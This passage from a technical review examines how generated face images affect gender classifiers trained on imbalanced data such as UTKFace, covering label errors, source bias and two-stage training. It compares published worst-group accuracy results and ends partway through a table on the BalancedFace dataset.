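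Full balancing adds 5,627 generated adult men to UTKFace's 103 real ones. If just 2% of the generated images showed women, the training set would contain 113 women labelled "man", more than the number of real men. Errors at that rate would do little harm if they were scattered, because the other 98% of the images would outweigh them. But generators tend to fail on particular kinds of face. If the errors were concentrated among men with long hair, for example, the classifier could learn to misclassify a whole type of person.

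How often a generated face doesn't match the intended gender depends on how the developer controls the generator. Newer models nearly always follow a prompt that names a gender. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) prompted FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 for groups of people of one race and gender. A separate classifier agreed with the requested gender for 99.7% of the faces. The paper's own method changes each person in a group picture by adjusting the generator's internal signals partway through generation. With the settings they chose, it produced the intended gender about 76% of the time. It makes group scenes more diverse, but using the intended gender as a training label would mislabel about one face in four.

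*Artefacts* are traces of the generation process that real photographs lack. Some are visible. In SynthFaces, images with very low colour saturation were black and white, and those with very high saturation had unnatural colours, light or make-up. Filtering out these and heavily stylised images removed about 3,000 faces. Karpukhin and colleagues acknowledge that subtler artefacts may remain and could make a model trained on the faces less accurate on real photographs.

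Neto and colleagues' results may include a less visible difference. Their attribute classifier couldn't clearly label most of the generated faces as smiling or not smiling. Averaged over all attributes, its results were unclear about equally often for real and generated faces, so it wasn't simply failing on generated images. The mouths or expressions probably differed from those in real faces, even though the pictures looked like ordinary faces.

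### Checking the faces with a fallible classifier

Most figures for gender and race in generated images come from other classifiers because, as Huber and colleagues point out, an invented person has no true gender or race to look up. They used a gender predictor that was right on 88.5% of a set of real photographs. If such a tool makes more mistakes on one group than another, a balanced dataset will look unbalanced, and correcting it will make it unbalanced.

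Suppose a generated set has 500 Black men and 500 Black women, and a classifier labels all of the men correctly but labels 40% of the women as men. It will count 700 men and 300 women. A developer who adds Black women until the two counts match will end up with 2,500 women and 500 men. An error rate of 40% is plausible, since *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* reports that InsightFace and DeepFace misclassified neutral faces of Black women at least 41.5% of the time.

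SynthFaces may have a milder form of the problem. Karpukhin and colleagues labelled existing datasets with FairFace to measure their balance. If they also used FairFace's labels to train their sampler, which seems likely, the sampler learned to match how FairFace labels each group, including its mistakes. The low label divergence of SynthFaces would then result partly from how the sampler was trained.

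#### The auditors' replies

Gupta and Brown labelled all their images with DeepFace. One of them checked 50 by eye and agreed with 48 of the labels. They concede that this is a small check by a single person, but argue that only an implausibly large error could turn an even split into 76.4% men. The arithmetic supports this for the overall figure, because DeepFace would have to label 53% of all women as men. For Black women, however, *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* measured a range of error rates that includes one that large. Black faces were 9.7% of Gupta and Brown's images, so a random sample of 50 would include about five, too few to show whether the labels for Black women are reliable.

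*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* used FairFace, which made far fewer errors on Black women, and tested it more thoroughly. The eight models generated 100 images for each combination of gender, race and age, and the researchers compared FairFace's labels with the prompts. The gender labels were nearly always right, and at least 97% were still right when the prompt also named an emotion. The researchers concluded that classifier errors couldn't explain the shifts they had found.

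This test treats the gender in the prompt as the correct label, although whether generators follow prompts is part of what needs checking. High agreement still means that the generator and the classifier are both mostly right, unless they make the same mistakes on the same faces. But it doesn't show that the classifier would do as well on real people. FairFace scored 97% on real portraits and 99.7% on Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's generated faces. The two sets differ in other ways, but the higher score is what we would expect if generated men and women look more typical of their gender than real people do. Such faces are easy to label, and a set of them would include few of the hard cases that a gender classifier most needs to learn.

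Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön compared three classifiers on 1,832 generated faces.

| Classifier | Gender agrees with prompt (%) | Race agrees with prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 99.7 | 95.7 |
| CLIP | 99.9 | 95.3 |
| DeepFace | 92.7 | 87.7 |

They regard the strong agreement among the three (0.94 for gender, where 1 is perfect) as an independent check, but it is not fully independent because both generators use CLIP to interpret the prompt. An error in how CLIP represents Black women could affect both the picture and the label. The overall figures can also hide poor accuracy on one group. If the eight combinations of race and gender in the test were equally large and all of DeepFace's gender errors fell on Black women, its accuracy on them would be only 42%.

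Another way to handle bias in the scoring tool is to compare differences between scores instead of the scores themselves. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) scored the attractiveness of generated faces and photographs with the same tools, took the difference between the two within each racial group, and compared those differences across groups. If a tool always scores Black faces two points too low, the subtraction cancels the error. The same approach would work for gender labels, given real photographs of each group. It fails if the tool misjudges generated faces, relative to photographs, by different amounts in different groups, as the paper acknowledges.

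Huber and colleagues' *consistency ratio* is the share of an invented person's images that get the person's most common label from a classifier. It requires several images of each person but no true labels. If a classifier labels 36 of 45 images of one person "man" and nine "woman", the ratio is 0.8, and either the generator or the classifier has made a mistake. The ratio detects only errors that vary between images, so a classifier that labels a woman "man" in every image gets a perfect score.

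Having people label a sample of generated faces from every group avoids the circularity of checking labels with a classifier. A gender classifier learns to reproduce how people perceive faces, so the judgement of several annotators is as valid a standard for a generated face as for a photograph. This works better for gender than for some racial categories. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, 19 participants recognised white, Black and Asian faces 89% to 97% of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces. If 5% of a group's labels are wrong, a sample of 200 faces is enough to estimate that rate to within about three percentage points, so UTKFace's four groups would need 800 faces.

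## When the classifier learns to tell generated from real

Full balancing also makes an image's origin (real or generated) a clue to the person's gender. In the reduced UTKFace set, it adds 5,627 generated men and no generated women to the adults. The table gives the share of male faces after balancing.

| | Real images (% male) | Generated images (% male) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1.8 | 100 |
| Children | 59.5 | 48.5 |
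| All | 14.0 | 67.2 |

A classifier that labeled every generated adult "man" and every real adult "woman" would be right on 99.1% of the adults in the training set, missing only the 103 real men. But the photographs it labels in use are all real, so it would label every man "woman". *Source bias* is the link in the training data between the target label and whether an image is real or generated.

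A trained classifier would probably combine this clue with differences between men's and women's faces. But the clue alone gives the wrong gender for only 103 of the 11,460 adult images, so training does little to discourage the shortcut. Testing on images held out from the balanced set wouldn't reveal the problem, because the shortcut works there too, so the test set has to consist of real photographs.

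### Why adding images can't remove the link

Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, prove that no choice of added images avoids this kind of link. Let Y be the target label, B the bias attribute and G the source, real or generated. If the real photographs link Y to B, then in every augmented dataset

P(Y | B, G) ≠ P(Y).

In other words, knowing the bias attribute and the source together always gives some information about the label.

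Adding generated images cannot make gender (Y) independent of age group (B) and image source (G) together, because it leaves the real images unchanged. In UTKFace, women outnumber men by 56 to 1 among the real adults, while boys outnumber girls by about 1.5 to 1 among the real children. Independence would require the ratio of female to male to be the same in both groups.

In the general case, suppose one population has a real photographs with label y and c with label y′, and the other has b and d. The theorem assumes that a > b and d > c. Independence would require a/c = b/d, or ad = bc, but these assumptions make ad larger than bc. The argument works whenever ad and bc differ, so it covers any dataset in which the label and the bias attribute are linked.

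The theorem's proof would also apply to extra photographs from a second camera, so the result isn't specific to generated images. It shows that a link exists, but not how strong it is or whether a classifier will use it. If the generator were perfect, the classifier couldn't tell generated faces from real ones, and the link would do no harm.

The theorem also assumes that the developer keeps every real photograph. The developer could remove the link by keeping only 103 adults and 636 children of each gender, then adding equal numbers of generated males and females in each age class, but this would discard 80% of the real photographs. Giving some photographs more weight in training could also remove the link without discarding any, as long as every group includes both real and generated images. Full balancing doesn't meet that condition because it includes no generated adult women.

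### Two ways of mixing

Qraitem and colleagues criticise two ways of combining real and generated images in a single training set. Uniform Synthetic Balancing is the full balancing described in earlier sections. Additive Synthetic Balancing keeps the unbalanced photographs and adds a generated set with equal numbers from every group, such as Ramaswamy and colleagues' paired faces.

Additive balancing with the same 15,517 generated images would add about 3,879 to each UTKFace group. Half of the generated adults would be men, so a generated image would no longer indicate a man. But a real adult would still almost certainly be a woman, so the classifier could learn to use facial features only for generated images and label real adults as women. Men would still be only 29% of all adults, so part of the original imbalance would remain.

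### Do classifiers use the source?

A classifier can only use whether an image is real or generated if it can detect the difference. Qraitem and colleagues point to earlier work showing that diffusion models leave fingerprints in their images. Other clues have nothing to do with the generator. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) lists image size, aspect ratio, compression format and preprocessing among the shortcuts that let detectors separate real from generated images. A developer can easily remove these by cropping, resizing and saving real and generated images in the same way.

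*Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that networks rely on whether an image is generated or real. It studies networks that learn new categories in stages. At each new stage, the real images of old categories are no longer available, so generated ones replace them. The images of old categories are then all generated and those of new categories all real, much like the images of men and women among UTKFace's adults. After training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the network assigned most real images of old categories to the new ones. It could still tell the categories within one stage apart, so it had learned what the objects looked like from the generated images.

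The study then reduced the influence of an image's source, real or generated, without changing the images. It subtracted each source's average from that source's features, then shrank what remained along the five directions in which real and generated images of the same categories differed most. Average accuracy rose from 33.3% to 67.7%. A further step moved the features of generated images towards those of real images in the same category and raised accuracy to 69.7%, close to the 70.5% from training on real images of every category. Most of the original loss in accuracy therefore came from the difference between sources, not from poor images. Without the correction, switching from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the newer Qwen-Image raised accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.3%.

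The same correction might work for a gender classifier. The developer would have to generate some faces of adult women, which full balancing doesn't require, and compare them with the 5,730 real ones. But the method assumes that generated images differ from real ones in the same way in every category. If a generator makes women more conventionally attractive but not men, a correction learned from women will be partly wrong for men. Removing the source directions completely also cut accuracy to 56.9%, presumably because they carry some information about the categories too.

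### Training in two stages

Qraitem and colleagues' remedy is to keep the two sources apart:

1. Train the classifier on generated images, with the same number from every group.
2. Continue training it on the real photographs.

Within each stage, all the images come from the same source, so the source can't help the classifier predict the label. Training ends with real photographs, the kind of image the classifier will be used on. But these photographs are still unbalanced, so the classifier may relearn the original bias from them. Qraitem and colleagues therefore also try Group-DRO and similar corrections in the second stage.

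The experiments used UTKFace, CelebA-HQ (classifying smiling, with gender as the bias attribute), and SpuCo Animals, where dogs and birds appear against typical backgrounds. Bias ratios ranged from 90% to 99.9%, starting at 95% for SpuCo Animals, and all three ways of using generated images used the same number of images. The results below are for SpuCo Animals with ordinary training, averaged over the bias ratios.

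| Training | Worst group, real images (%) | Average group, real images (%) | Worst group, generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 30.6 | 68.1 | – |
| Generated only | 51.2 | 77.0 | – |
| Additive balancing, one stage | 48.9 | 76.8 | 80.7 |
| Full balancing, one stage | 59.5 | 75.6 | 68.7 |
| Real, then generated | 59.6 | 82.8 | – |
| Generated, then real | 72.6 | 83.4 | 89.2 |

Changing the training order hardly affected average group accuracy but changed the worst group's accuracy by 13 points. Qraitem and colleagues think a classifier trained last on generated images fits them too closely.

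With additive balancing, the classifier did well on the worst group of generated images, where its training data was balanced, but badly on the worst group of real images, where the data was unbalanced. Source bias would produce this pattern. However, the two-stage classifier also did 17 points better on generated images than on real ones. Generated images may simply be easier to classify, so the size of the gap under additive balancing is not a clean measure of source bias.

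#### What the first stage contributes

The generated images need to be balanced for the first stage to have its full effect. On CelebA-HQ, averaged over all bias ratios, worst-group accuracy was:

- 58.9% without generated images
- 69.6% when the generated images copied the imbalance of the real ones
- 77.6% when the prompts didn't mention gender
- 82.3% when the generated images were balanced.

Nearly half of the total gain came from generated images that weren't balanced. Some of the method's benefit must then come from extra training on the task, so comparing it with training on real photographs alone doesn't show how much balancing contributes.

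Correcting for the source within a single stage also helped, but less than two-stage training. Qraitem and colleagues applied the corrections to every combination of bias attribute and source, which doubles the number of groups. Averaged over the three datasets, this raised the worst-group accuracy of additive balancing from 52.6% to as much as 69.0%. Two-stage training reached 70.3% without any correction, and using Group-DRO or oversampling small groups in the second stage added about three points.

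#### A mathematical reason to separate the stages

Li and Zou (2026) show in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* that mixing real and generated data can do harm even when a model can't detect the source. They study a model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Real and generated examples have the same kinds of features, but the numbers to predict follow slightly different weights. The difference between the two sets of weights is δ, and the generated share of the data is p.

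If the examples arrive in random order, training settles on a compromise, the real weights plus p × δ. The excess error then approaches a floor proportional to

p² × |δ|²,

where |δ| counts a difference more heavily if it affects a feature that varies a lot. More data in the same proportions can't lower this floor.

Suppose a single feature has a true weight of 2, but the generated data implies a weight of 2.5. With p = 0.68, the generated share of the fully balanced UTKFace set, the model learns 2 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 2.34. Halving p would reduce the floor on the excess error to a quarter of its value. In two-stage training, the model first learns 2.5 from the generated data, then training on real data moves the weight towards 2. With this method, the excess error goes to zero as both sets grow.

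Li and Zou also give the exact condition for two-stage training to beat training on the same real data alone. After the first stage, the model must be closer on average to the right answer than it was at the start. This distance counts only errors that would remain after the second stage, which uses real data, and it includes chance variation from the limited number of generated examples. Generated data is therefore most useful for correcting errors that the available photographs can't correct, such as errors on adult men when there are only 103 of them.

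But the theory doesn't cover the main weakness of the second stage. It assumes that enough real data leads to the right answer, whereas a classifier trained on the reduced UTKFace set would learn that nearly all adults are women.

#### When mixing does as well or better

*Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data* (2025) compared training on a simple mix of real and synthetic images with training on synthetic images first and then fine-tuning on real ones. Fine-tuning was usually better, but mixing was clearly better for a convolutional network on DomainNet, where the synthetic images were black-and-white sketches. The study's explanation is that training on sketches made the network's early layers respond to extreme edges, and later training on photographs couldn't easily undo this. Generated faces are much closer to photographs than sketches are,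 but a first stage with many greyscale faces could cause a milder form of this problem.

Mixing can also work when there are plenty of real images. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) added 40,000 generated images, balanced by demographic group, to between 500 and 58,499 real ones. With about 20,000 real images or more, classifiers trained on the mix did better on average across ten sex and age groups than a classifier trained on all 58,499 real images alone. With 500 real images, the mix did worse, which the study attributes to the generated images overwhelming the real ones. But the classifier it was compared with had over a hundred times as many real images, so the result doesn't show that 500 real images alone would have done better than the mix.

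### Keeping the original bias from returning

Basu and colleagues change the second stage to limit how much of the original bias the classifier can relearn. After the first stage, they freeze every layer except the last and retrain that layer on the real photographs, with equal numbers of each target label in every batch. The last layer only weights features that the earlier layers compute, so retraining it can't create new features that support the old shortcut. It can still give more weight to existing ones, such as signs of age.

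Using images generated from prompts alone, this version had a higher worst-group accuracy than Qraitem and colleagues' method on Waterbirds (74.6% against 69.5%) and CelebA hair colour (76.4% against 68.9%), but not on UTKFace. The advantage on CelebA was much larger at a bias ratio of 99.9% (77.1% against 22.8%). But Basu and colleagues also filtered the images and added a loss term that draws images with the same label together, so last-layer retraining may not explain the whole advantage.

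They also compared their two stages with mixing everything in one. The table gives worst-group accuracy with images from clustered DreamBooth.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA, hair colour | UTKFace, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 63.7 | 47.8 | 74.3 |
| All real plus balanced generated, one stage | 77.9 | 48.3 | 74.8 |
| Real and generated in equal groups, one stage | 79.1 | 46.7 | 70.4 |
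| Generated only (first stage) | 87.4 | 83.9 | 66.9 |
| Generated, then last layer on real | 88.1 | 84.1 | 76.0 |

On CelebA, a classifier trained only on generated images scored 83.9%, while one trained on both generated images and real photographs scored 48.3%, almost the same as with real photographs alone. The classifier trained on both seems to have learned nothing about real photographs from the generated images. Source bias would explain this. The large number of real photographs in CelebA may also have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because making the groups equal in size didn't help either.

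The result for gender is much less clear. The two-stage classifier scored 1.2 points higher than the one trained on everything at once, but its score varied by about that much between runs. Training on generated faces alone gave the lowest score, so the real photographs did most to help the worst group. In this test, source bias either had little effect on the gender classifier or hurt it no more than the flaws in the generated faces hurt two-stage training. Qraitem and colleagues found a much larger advantage for two-stage training on UTKFace, over ten points at a bias ratio of 95%.

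Another way to stop the bias returning is to use only a balanced subset of the real data in the second stage. On CelebA, where that leaves 1,387 photographs per group, retraining the whole network on the subset gave 88.8%, compared with 85.0% for retraining the last layer on all the real data. On UTKFace, with 103 photographs per group, the same method gave 74.6%, slightly below the 76.0% in the table. Retraining only the last layer on those 412 photographs gave 70.2%. Discarding real photographs seems to help only when the smallest group is fairly large.

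#### Real images first

*AIM-Fair* reverses the order. It starts from a classifier trained on unbalanced photographs and fine-tunes it on balanced generated images, so nobody has to label the groups in the real data. The risk is that the classifier adapts to generated faces and gets worse on real ones. To limit this, the method updates only some of the network's parameters. It chooses them by comparing the changes that three sets of images would make to each parameter:

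- If real and generated sets with a similar imbalance would change a parameter in nearly the same way, it isn't sensitive to the source.
- If unbalanced and balanced generated sets would change it very differently, it matters for fairness.

The method updates only parameters that rank high on both criteria. This restriction is fairly loose, because in the best setting each list of high-ranking parameters included about 88% of the network's parameters.

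For classifying smiling in CelebA, with gender as the bias attribute, worst-group accuracy was 71.5% after training on real images and 73.7% after mixing in balanced generated ones. Fine-tuning the whole network on the generated images raised it to 82.7%, and fine-tuning only selected parameters raised it to 84.2%. The best of several random selections of parameters reached 82.2%, so most of the gain came from training on the two sources separately and a small part from the choice of parameters. Fine-tuning only the last layer gave 77.4%. That layer can only reweight features learned from unbalanced photographs, whereas Basu and colleagues' network learns its features from balanced images.

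The differences were smaller for gender on UTKFace, with race as the bias attribute: 82.1% for mixing and 84.3% for selective fine-tuning.

### Changing the loss or the sampling

Some remedies keep real and generated images in the same training stage but treat them differently. For example, Ramachandran and Rattani exclude generated variants from backpropagation. Another option is to give generated images less weight in the loss.

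Alonso and colleagues weight a generated image's labels differently. The attribute they set out to add, such as baldness, gets full weight. Other attributes named in the prompt get half weight because the generator sometimes leaves them out, and the method ignores attributes that the prompt doesn't determine. The table shows how the weight for the prompt's other attributes affected the F1 score for baldness on three collections.

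| Weight | RAPv1 | RAPv2 | RAPzs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generated images | 47.5 | 66.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.25 | 61.3 | 65.2 | 14.3 |
| 0.5 | 63.5 | 68.2 | 40.0 |
| 0.75 | 53.3 | 64.8 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 18.2 |

A weight of 0.5 did best or tied for best each time, but the scores on RAPzs vary so much that chance probably plays a large part.

This scheme protects against wrong labels more than against source bias. If every generated adult in the UTKFace set had half the usual weight, all of them would still be men, so the shortcut would remain. The groups would also no longer be balanced.

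The sampling scheme in *Data Factory with Minimal Human Effort Using VLMs* (2025) comes closer to removing the link between an image's source and its label. It generates several versions of every real image. Each time training draws an image, it uses one of the generated versions with a fixed probability and the original otherwise. Because the probability is the same for all images, the source adds no information about the label, but the imbalance between groups remains.

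A developer could combine this with balanced sampling by drawing equally from all four UTKFace groups and using generated images for half of each group. Men would then make up half of the adults in both the real and the generated images. But this would repeat the 103 real men many times, which brings back the risk that the classifier memorises them.

Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, deal with pictures in which a generator has changed only the background. Comparing the picture before and after editing shows which pixels changed. Training then minimises

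classification error + α × (sensitivity of the answer to the changed pixels)²,

so the classifier learns to ignore the generated part. On Waterbirds, accuracy rose from 71.4% with edited images alone to 80.7% with the penalty. On two other collections, the gain was less than one point. The method could help if a gender classifier were relying on backgrounds. It can't help with a wholly generated face, because the pixels it would tell the classifier to ignore are the ones that show the person.

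## Measured effects on gender classification

The UTKFace experiment by Basu and colleagues is the most direct test of whether generated faces help a gender classifier on real photographs. Gender is the target label and age is the bias attribute. At the 90% bias ratio, the training set has 103 real photographs of adult men and 636 of girls. At 99.9%, it would have about seven photographs of the two groups combined.

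| Training | Worst group, 90% | Average group, 90% | Worst group, 99.9% | Average group, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only, ordinary | 74.3 | 84.5 | 31.0 | 48.9 |
| Real only, Group-DRO | 81.6 | 85.9 | 30.5 | 50.3 |
| Real only, SELF | 65.9 | 82.3 | 0.6 | 50.5 |
| Prompting alone | 62.0 | 83.3 | 67.8 | 82.7 |
| LoRA | 68.6 | 85.6 | 64.5 | 82.4 |
| DreamBooth | 57.9 | 80.9 | 66.9 | 77.1 |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 76.0 | 83.5 | 60.5 | 80.8 |
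| Two-stage method, rerun | 67.4 | 81.4 | 55.0 | 68.0 |

SELF, like Group-DRO, corrects for bias without generated images. With prompting alone, LoRA, or either version of DreamBooth, the classifier trains on generated faces and then retrains only its last layer on real ones. The bottom row shows a rerun of Qraitem and colleagues' method, which retrains every layer.

### With hundreds of real examples

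At the 90% ratio, four of the five classifiers that used generated faces scored 6 to 16 points lower on the worst-performing group than ordinary training did. Only clustered DreamBooth scored higher, by 1.7 points. Its score varied by about 1.2 points between runs, compared with about 3.9 points for the other generation methods. These figures for variation are only a rough guide, because LoRA and DreamBooth have identical standard deviations for all four of their scores, which is probably a copying error.

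Even the small gain from clustered DreamBooth may come from the extra loss term, which draws images with the same label together, rather than from the generated faces. Without that term, worst-group accuracy was 72.7%, below the 74.3% for ordinary training. The ordinary classifier presumably trained without the term, and a developer could add it to training on real photographs too.

Generated faces seem to have hurt the classifier on its worst group but helped it on the other three. If the averages in the table count all four groups equally, those three averaged 87.9% with ordinary training, 90.4% with prompting alone and 91.3% with LoRA.

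A likely reason is that, in the pipeline Basu and colleagues use, every layer except the last learns about faces only from generated images. The classifier may therefore lack features that separate real men from real women. Ordinary training, by contrast, adapts the whole network to 7,403 real faces, 739 of them from the two scarce groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy at the 90% ratio after each stage.

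| Source of the faces | After generated faces | After last layer on real faces | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 68.0 | 62.0 | −6.0 |
| LoRA | 57.0 | 68.6 | +11.6 |
| DreamBooth | 56.2 | 57.9 | +1.7 |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 66.9 | 76.0 | +9.1 |

None of the four generated sets matched the real photographs on its own. With prompting alone, the real photographs lowered the worst group's accuracy further, perhaps because the last layer gave more weight to signs of age, which go with gender in 90% of those photographs. LoRA and clustered DreamBooth gained far more from the same photographs. Their generators were trained on UTKFace, so the classifier's features may have suited real UTKFace faces once the last layer had adjusted. But the single DreamBooth model was also trained on UTKFace and gained less than two points.

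### With almost none

At a bias ratio of 99.9%, ordinary training fell by 43 points to 31.0%, while every method with generated faces stayed at 55% or above. Prompting alone did best, at 67.8%. It uses the same prompts at both bias ratios, so the loss of real examples couldn't make its faces worse. The fine-tuned generators, by contrast, had to produce girls using models trained on boys, and men using models trained on women. Prompting alone scored higher than it had at 90%, which may be due to chance or to the filter, since at 99.9% images were filtered only by how well they matched the text.

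Whether generated faces help on this task therefore depends on how many real ones the developer has. They start to help somewhere between 739 and about seven real photographs of the two scarce groups. If the numbers of adult women and boys stay the same, bias ratios of 95%, 97% and 99% would leave about 351, 206 and 67 real photographs of those groups. Basu and colleagues tested none of these ratios, and most developers with an unbalanced dataset are probably somewhere in that range.

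The size of the benefit at 99.9% is less certain than its direction, because the baseline results look odd. A classifier that relied on age alone would get nearly all adult women and boys right and nearly all adult men and girls wrong, averaging about 50%. SELF fits this pattern, with 0.6% on the worst group and an average of 50.5%, but ordinary training doesn't. If ordinary training's 48.9% average weights the groups equally and no group is below 31.0%, its accuracy on adult women and boys averaged at most 67%, which is surprisingly low for the two groups that make up almost the whole training set. Either the average uses different weights or something went wrong in training. If training went wrong, a better-trained baseline might have done better or worse on the scarce groups.

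The extra loss term also mattered more here. Without it, clustered DreamBooth scored 49.6% instead of 60.5%. The lower score is still 18.6 points above ordinary training, so the generated faces probably account for most of the improvement.

### Why girls may stay the worst group

A group can have low accuracy for reasons other than scarcity. At the 99.9% ratio, girls were the worst group for clustered DreamBooth, with 60.5% accuracy. Basu and colleagues describe this as a fall of 15.5 points from the 90% ratio, which suggests that girls were the worst group at 90% too, although they had six times as many real photographs as adult men.

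Young children's faces give a classifier few cues to their gender. Raman, ELKarazle and Then (2023), in *Artificially Generated Facial Images for Gender Classification Using Deep Learning*, left toddlers out of their training set because it was impossible to identify the toddlers' gender from the images. The classifier that Bahiru and colleagues trained on BalancedFace correctly classified 68% of both girls and boys aged two or under, but only 55% of boys aged three to nine. The child class in the UTKFace experiment covers everyone aged ten or under.

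Adding more generated girls will help only if the generator gives them features that real girls have, not just conventional signs such as long hair and bows. Some improvement is possible, since Group-DRO reached at least 81.6% on every group.

### Group-DRO as a rival

At the 90% ratio, Group-DRO beat every method that used generated faces. Its worst-group accuracy was 5.6 points higher than that of clustered DreamBooth, and it also had the highest average accuracy. Group-DRO requires training one classifier on the existing photographs, while clustered DreamBooth also requires 20 fine-tuned generators and 20,000 images.

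Group-DRO needs a group label for every real photograph, in this case the person's age class and gender. Fine-tuning a generator on each group needs the same labels. Prompting alone could work without them if the filter checked only how well each generated face matched the text, but at the 90% ratio ordinary training would have worked better.

Group-DRO had only about seven photographs of adult men and girls to reweight, and its worst-group accuracy was 30.5%, no better than ordinary training. Basu and colleagues tried combining the two approaches on their other datasets at the 99.9% ratio. They trained first on faces or birds generated by clustered DreamBooth, then applied Group-DRO to the real images.

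| Training, 99.9% bias ratio | Waterbirds | CelebA, hair colour |
|---|---|---|
| Group-DRO alone | 23.5 | 27.2 |
| Generated, then Group-DRO | 81.8 | 64.4 |
| Generated, then last layer on real | 84.2 | 81.8 |

Adding the generated images restored Group-DRO's performance, but retraining only the last layer worked better, especially on CelebA. Group-DRO can still change the whole network to fit a few photographs, which is harder to do when retraining only the last layer.

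Qraitem and colleagues also found that the two approaches can be combined. Training first on generated images raised Group-DRO's worst-group accuracy by 13 points, averaged over their three datasets and all bias ratios. That average includes the severe ratios at which Group-DRO has almost nothing to reweight, so it doesn't show that a developer with a few hundred real examples would benefit. Comparing Group-DRO on UTKFace at 90% with and without the generated-image stage would settle this for gender, but Basu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

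### The two-stage method and its rerun

In the original experiments, two-stage training did much better on UTKFace than mixing generated and real faces in one stage. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over five bias ratios from 90% to 99.9%. For the second column, Qraitem and colleagues pixelated and blurred the generated images and added noise, all at the strongest setting.

| Use of the generated faces | Normal images | Degraded images |
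|---|---|---|
| Full balancing, one stage | 36.5 | 29.5 |
| Additive balancing, one stage | 40.2 | 32.9 |
| Generated, then real | 56.2 | 50.6 |

In this test, the training method mattered more than the quality of the faces. Two-stage training with badly degraded faces beat one-stage training with clean ones by more than ten points.

In the rerun by Basu and colleagues, two-stage training scored 67.4% at the 90% bias ratio, seven points below ordinary training, and 55.0% at 99.9%, 24 points above it. These scores are in line with the original average of 56.2% over five ratios, four of which are more severe than 90%. The rerun looks less favourable mainly because the comparison is different. The original table shows that two-stage training is better than other ways of using generated faces, while the rerun shows that at a moderate bias ratio it can still be worse than using none.

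The set-ups were otherwise similar. Both papers used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and trained the same type of classifier, a ResNet-50 network pre-trained on ImageNet, for 20 passes through the data. Balancing the 90% dataset takes 15,517 generated images, close to the 15,000 that Basu and colleagues kept for their own methods.

Tuning is the most likely source of any remaining gap. For each dataset, bias ratio and method, Qraitem and colleagues searched for the best learning rate (how far each training step changes the network) and chose whether to freeze the layers that rescale the network's inputs. Basu and colleagues used one fixed set of values for their own methods because their validation sets weren't balanced by group. They don't say how they tuned their rerun of the two-stage method. If they used fixed values there too, the method may work better than their results suggest.

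Qraitem and colleagues tuned their settings on a validation set with at least ten photographs from each group. In a group of ten, one photograph changes the accuracy by ten percentage points, so the search may have picked some settings by luck. Careful tuning also requires real examples of the scarce group that the developer could otherwise train on.

Some of the learning rates they chose are extremely small. For at least one UTKFace setting, the rate was 10⁻⁹, which is below the search range reported in the paper. Their training algorithm, Adam, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so even 10,000 steps would move a weight by only about 0.00001. If that rate applied to the second stage, the network best avoided relearning the bias when it learned almost nothing from the real photographs.

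### Training on generated faces alone

Privacy studies test whether generated faces can replace real ones entirely, which is harder than filling gaps in real data. The reported results are surprisingly good.

Raman and colleagues trained three gender classifiers on 11,009 faces from StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2. Three people judged the gender of each face from features such as the jawline and facial hair. The classifiers were right on 94% to 95% of real photographs, averaged over UTKFace and another collection. Basu and colleagues got a much lower average group accuracy, about 82%, from prompted faces before adding real ones, but the tests differ. Half of the groups in Basu and colleagues' test are children, while an average over all of UTKFace counts mostly older people. Raman and colleagues compared their classifiers with published results rather than with the same networks trained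 on real faces, so how switching to generated faces affects accuracy remains unknown.

Ghosh's *Exploring the Janus Face of Synthetic Images* describes a newer test with more than 40,000 faces of varied age, gender and ethnicity, generated by seven diffusion models. Classifiers for age, gender and ethnicity trained on these faces matched those trained on real photographs, and did better in some tests on a different dataset. Testing on a different dataset fairly measures how well a classifier works on unfamiliar photographs. It also removes an advantage of real training data, because a classifier trained on one real collection learns that collection's lighting, framing and mix of people, which may not help on another.

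The broadest controlled comparison is *On Which Data Distribution (Synthetic or Real) We Should Rely* (A, Kumar and Agarwal, 2025). It compares training on real faces with training on generated ones for eight gender classification networks, including both convolutional networks and vision transformers, across four datasets and six types of image corruption. The corruptions matter because generators tend to produce clean, well-lit portraits, and a classifier trained only on those may fail on a blurred or noisy photograph. Using eight networks also makes it less likely that a result is specific to one network's design.

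The study's stated aims are overall effectiveness and resistance to corruption, not differences between groups. A good overall score is weak evidence about those differences. In the UTKFace experiment, a developer who compared only average group accuracy would have chosen LoRA over ordinary training (85.6% against 84.5%), even though LoRA's worst-group accuracy was 5.7 points lower.

### Balancing with real photographs

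A developer can also fill the gaps with real faces from other collections. Bahiru and colleagues built BalancedFace (October 2025) by pooling FairFace, UTKFace and other datasets, then balancing the images across 189 combinations of age, race and gender. They describe the images as real and unedited but also mention using augmentation, which normally means adding altered copies of existing photographs.

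They then trained the same type of classifier on UTKFace, FairFace and BalancedFace. The table shows the percentage of each group that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Group | UTKFace | FairFace | BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 83.0 | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| Black women | 55.0 | 65.0 | 72.1 |
| East Asian women | 88.2 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Indian women | 76.0 | 75.5 | 77.3 |
| Southeast Asian women | 86.5 | 80.7 | 79.0 |
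| White men | 80.1 | 74.7 | 76.0 |
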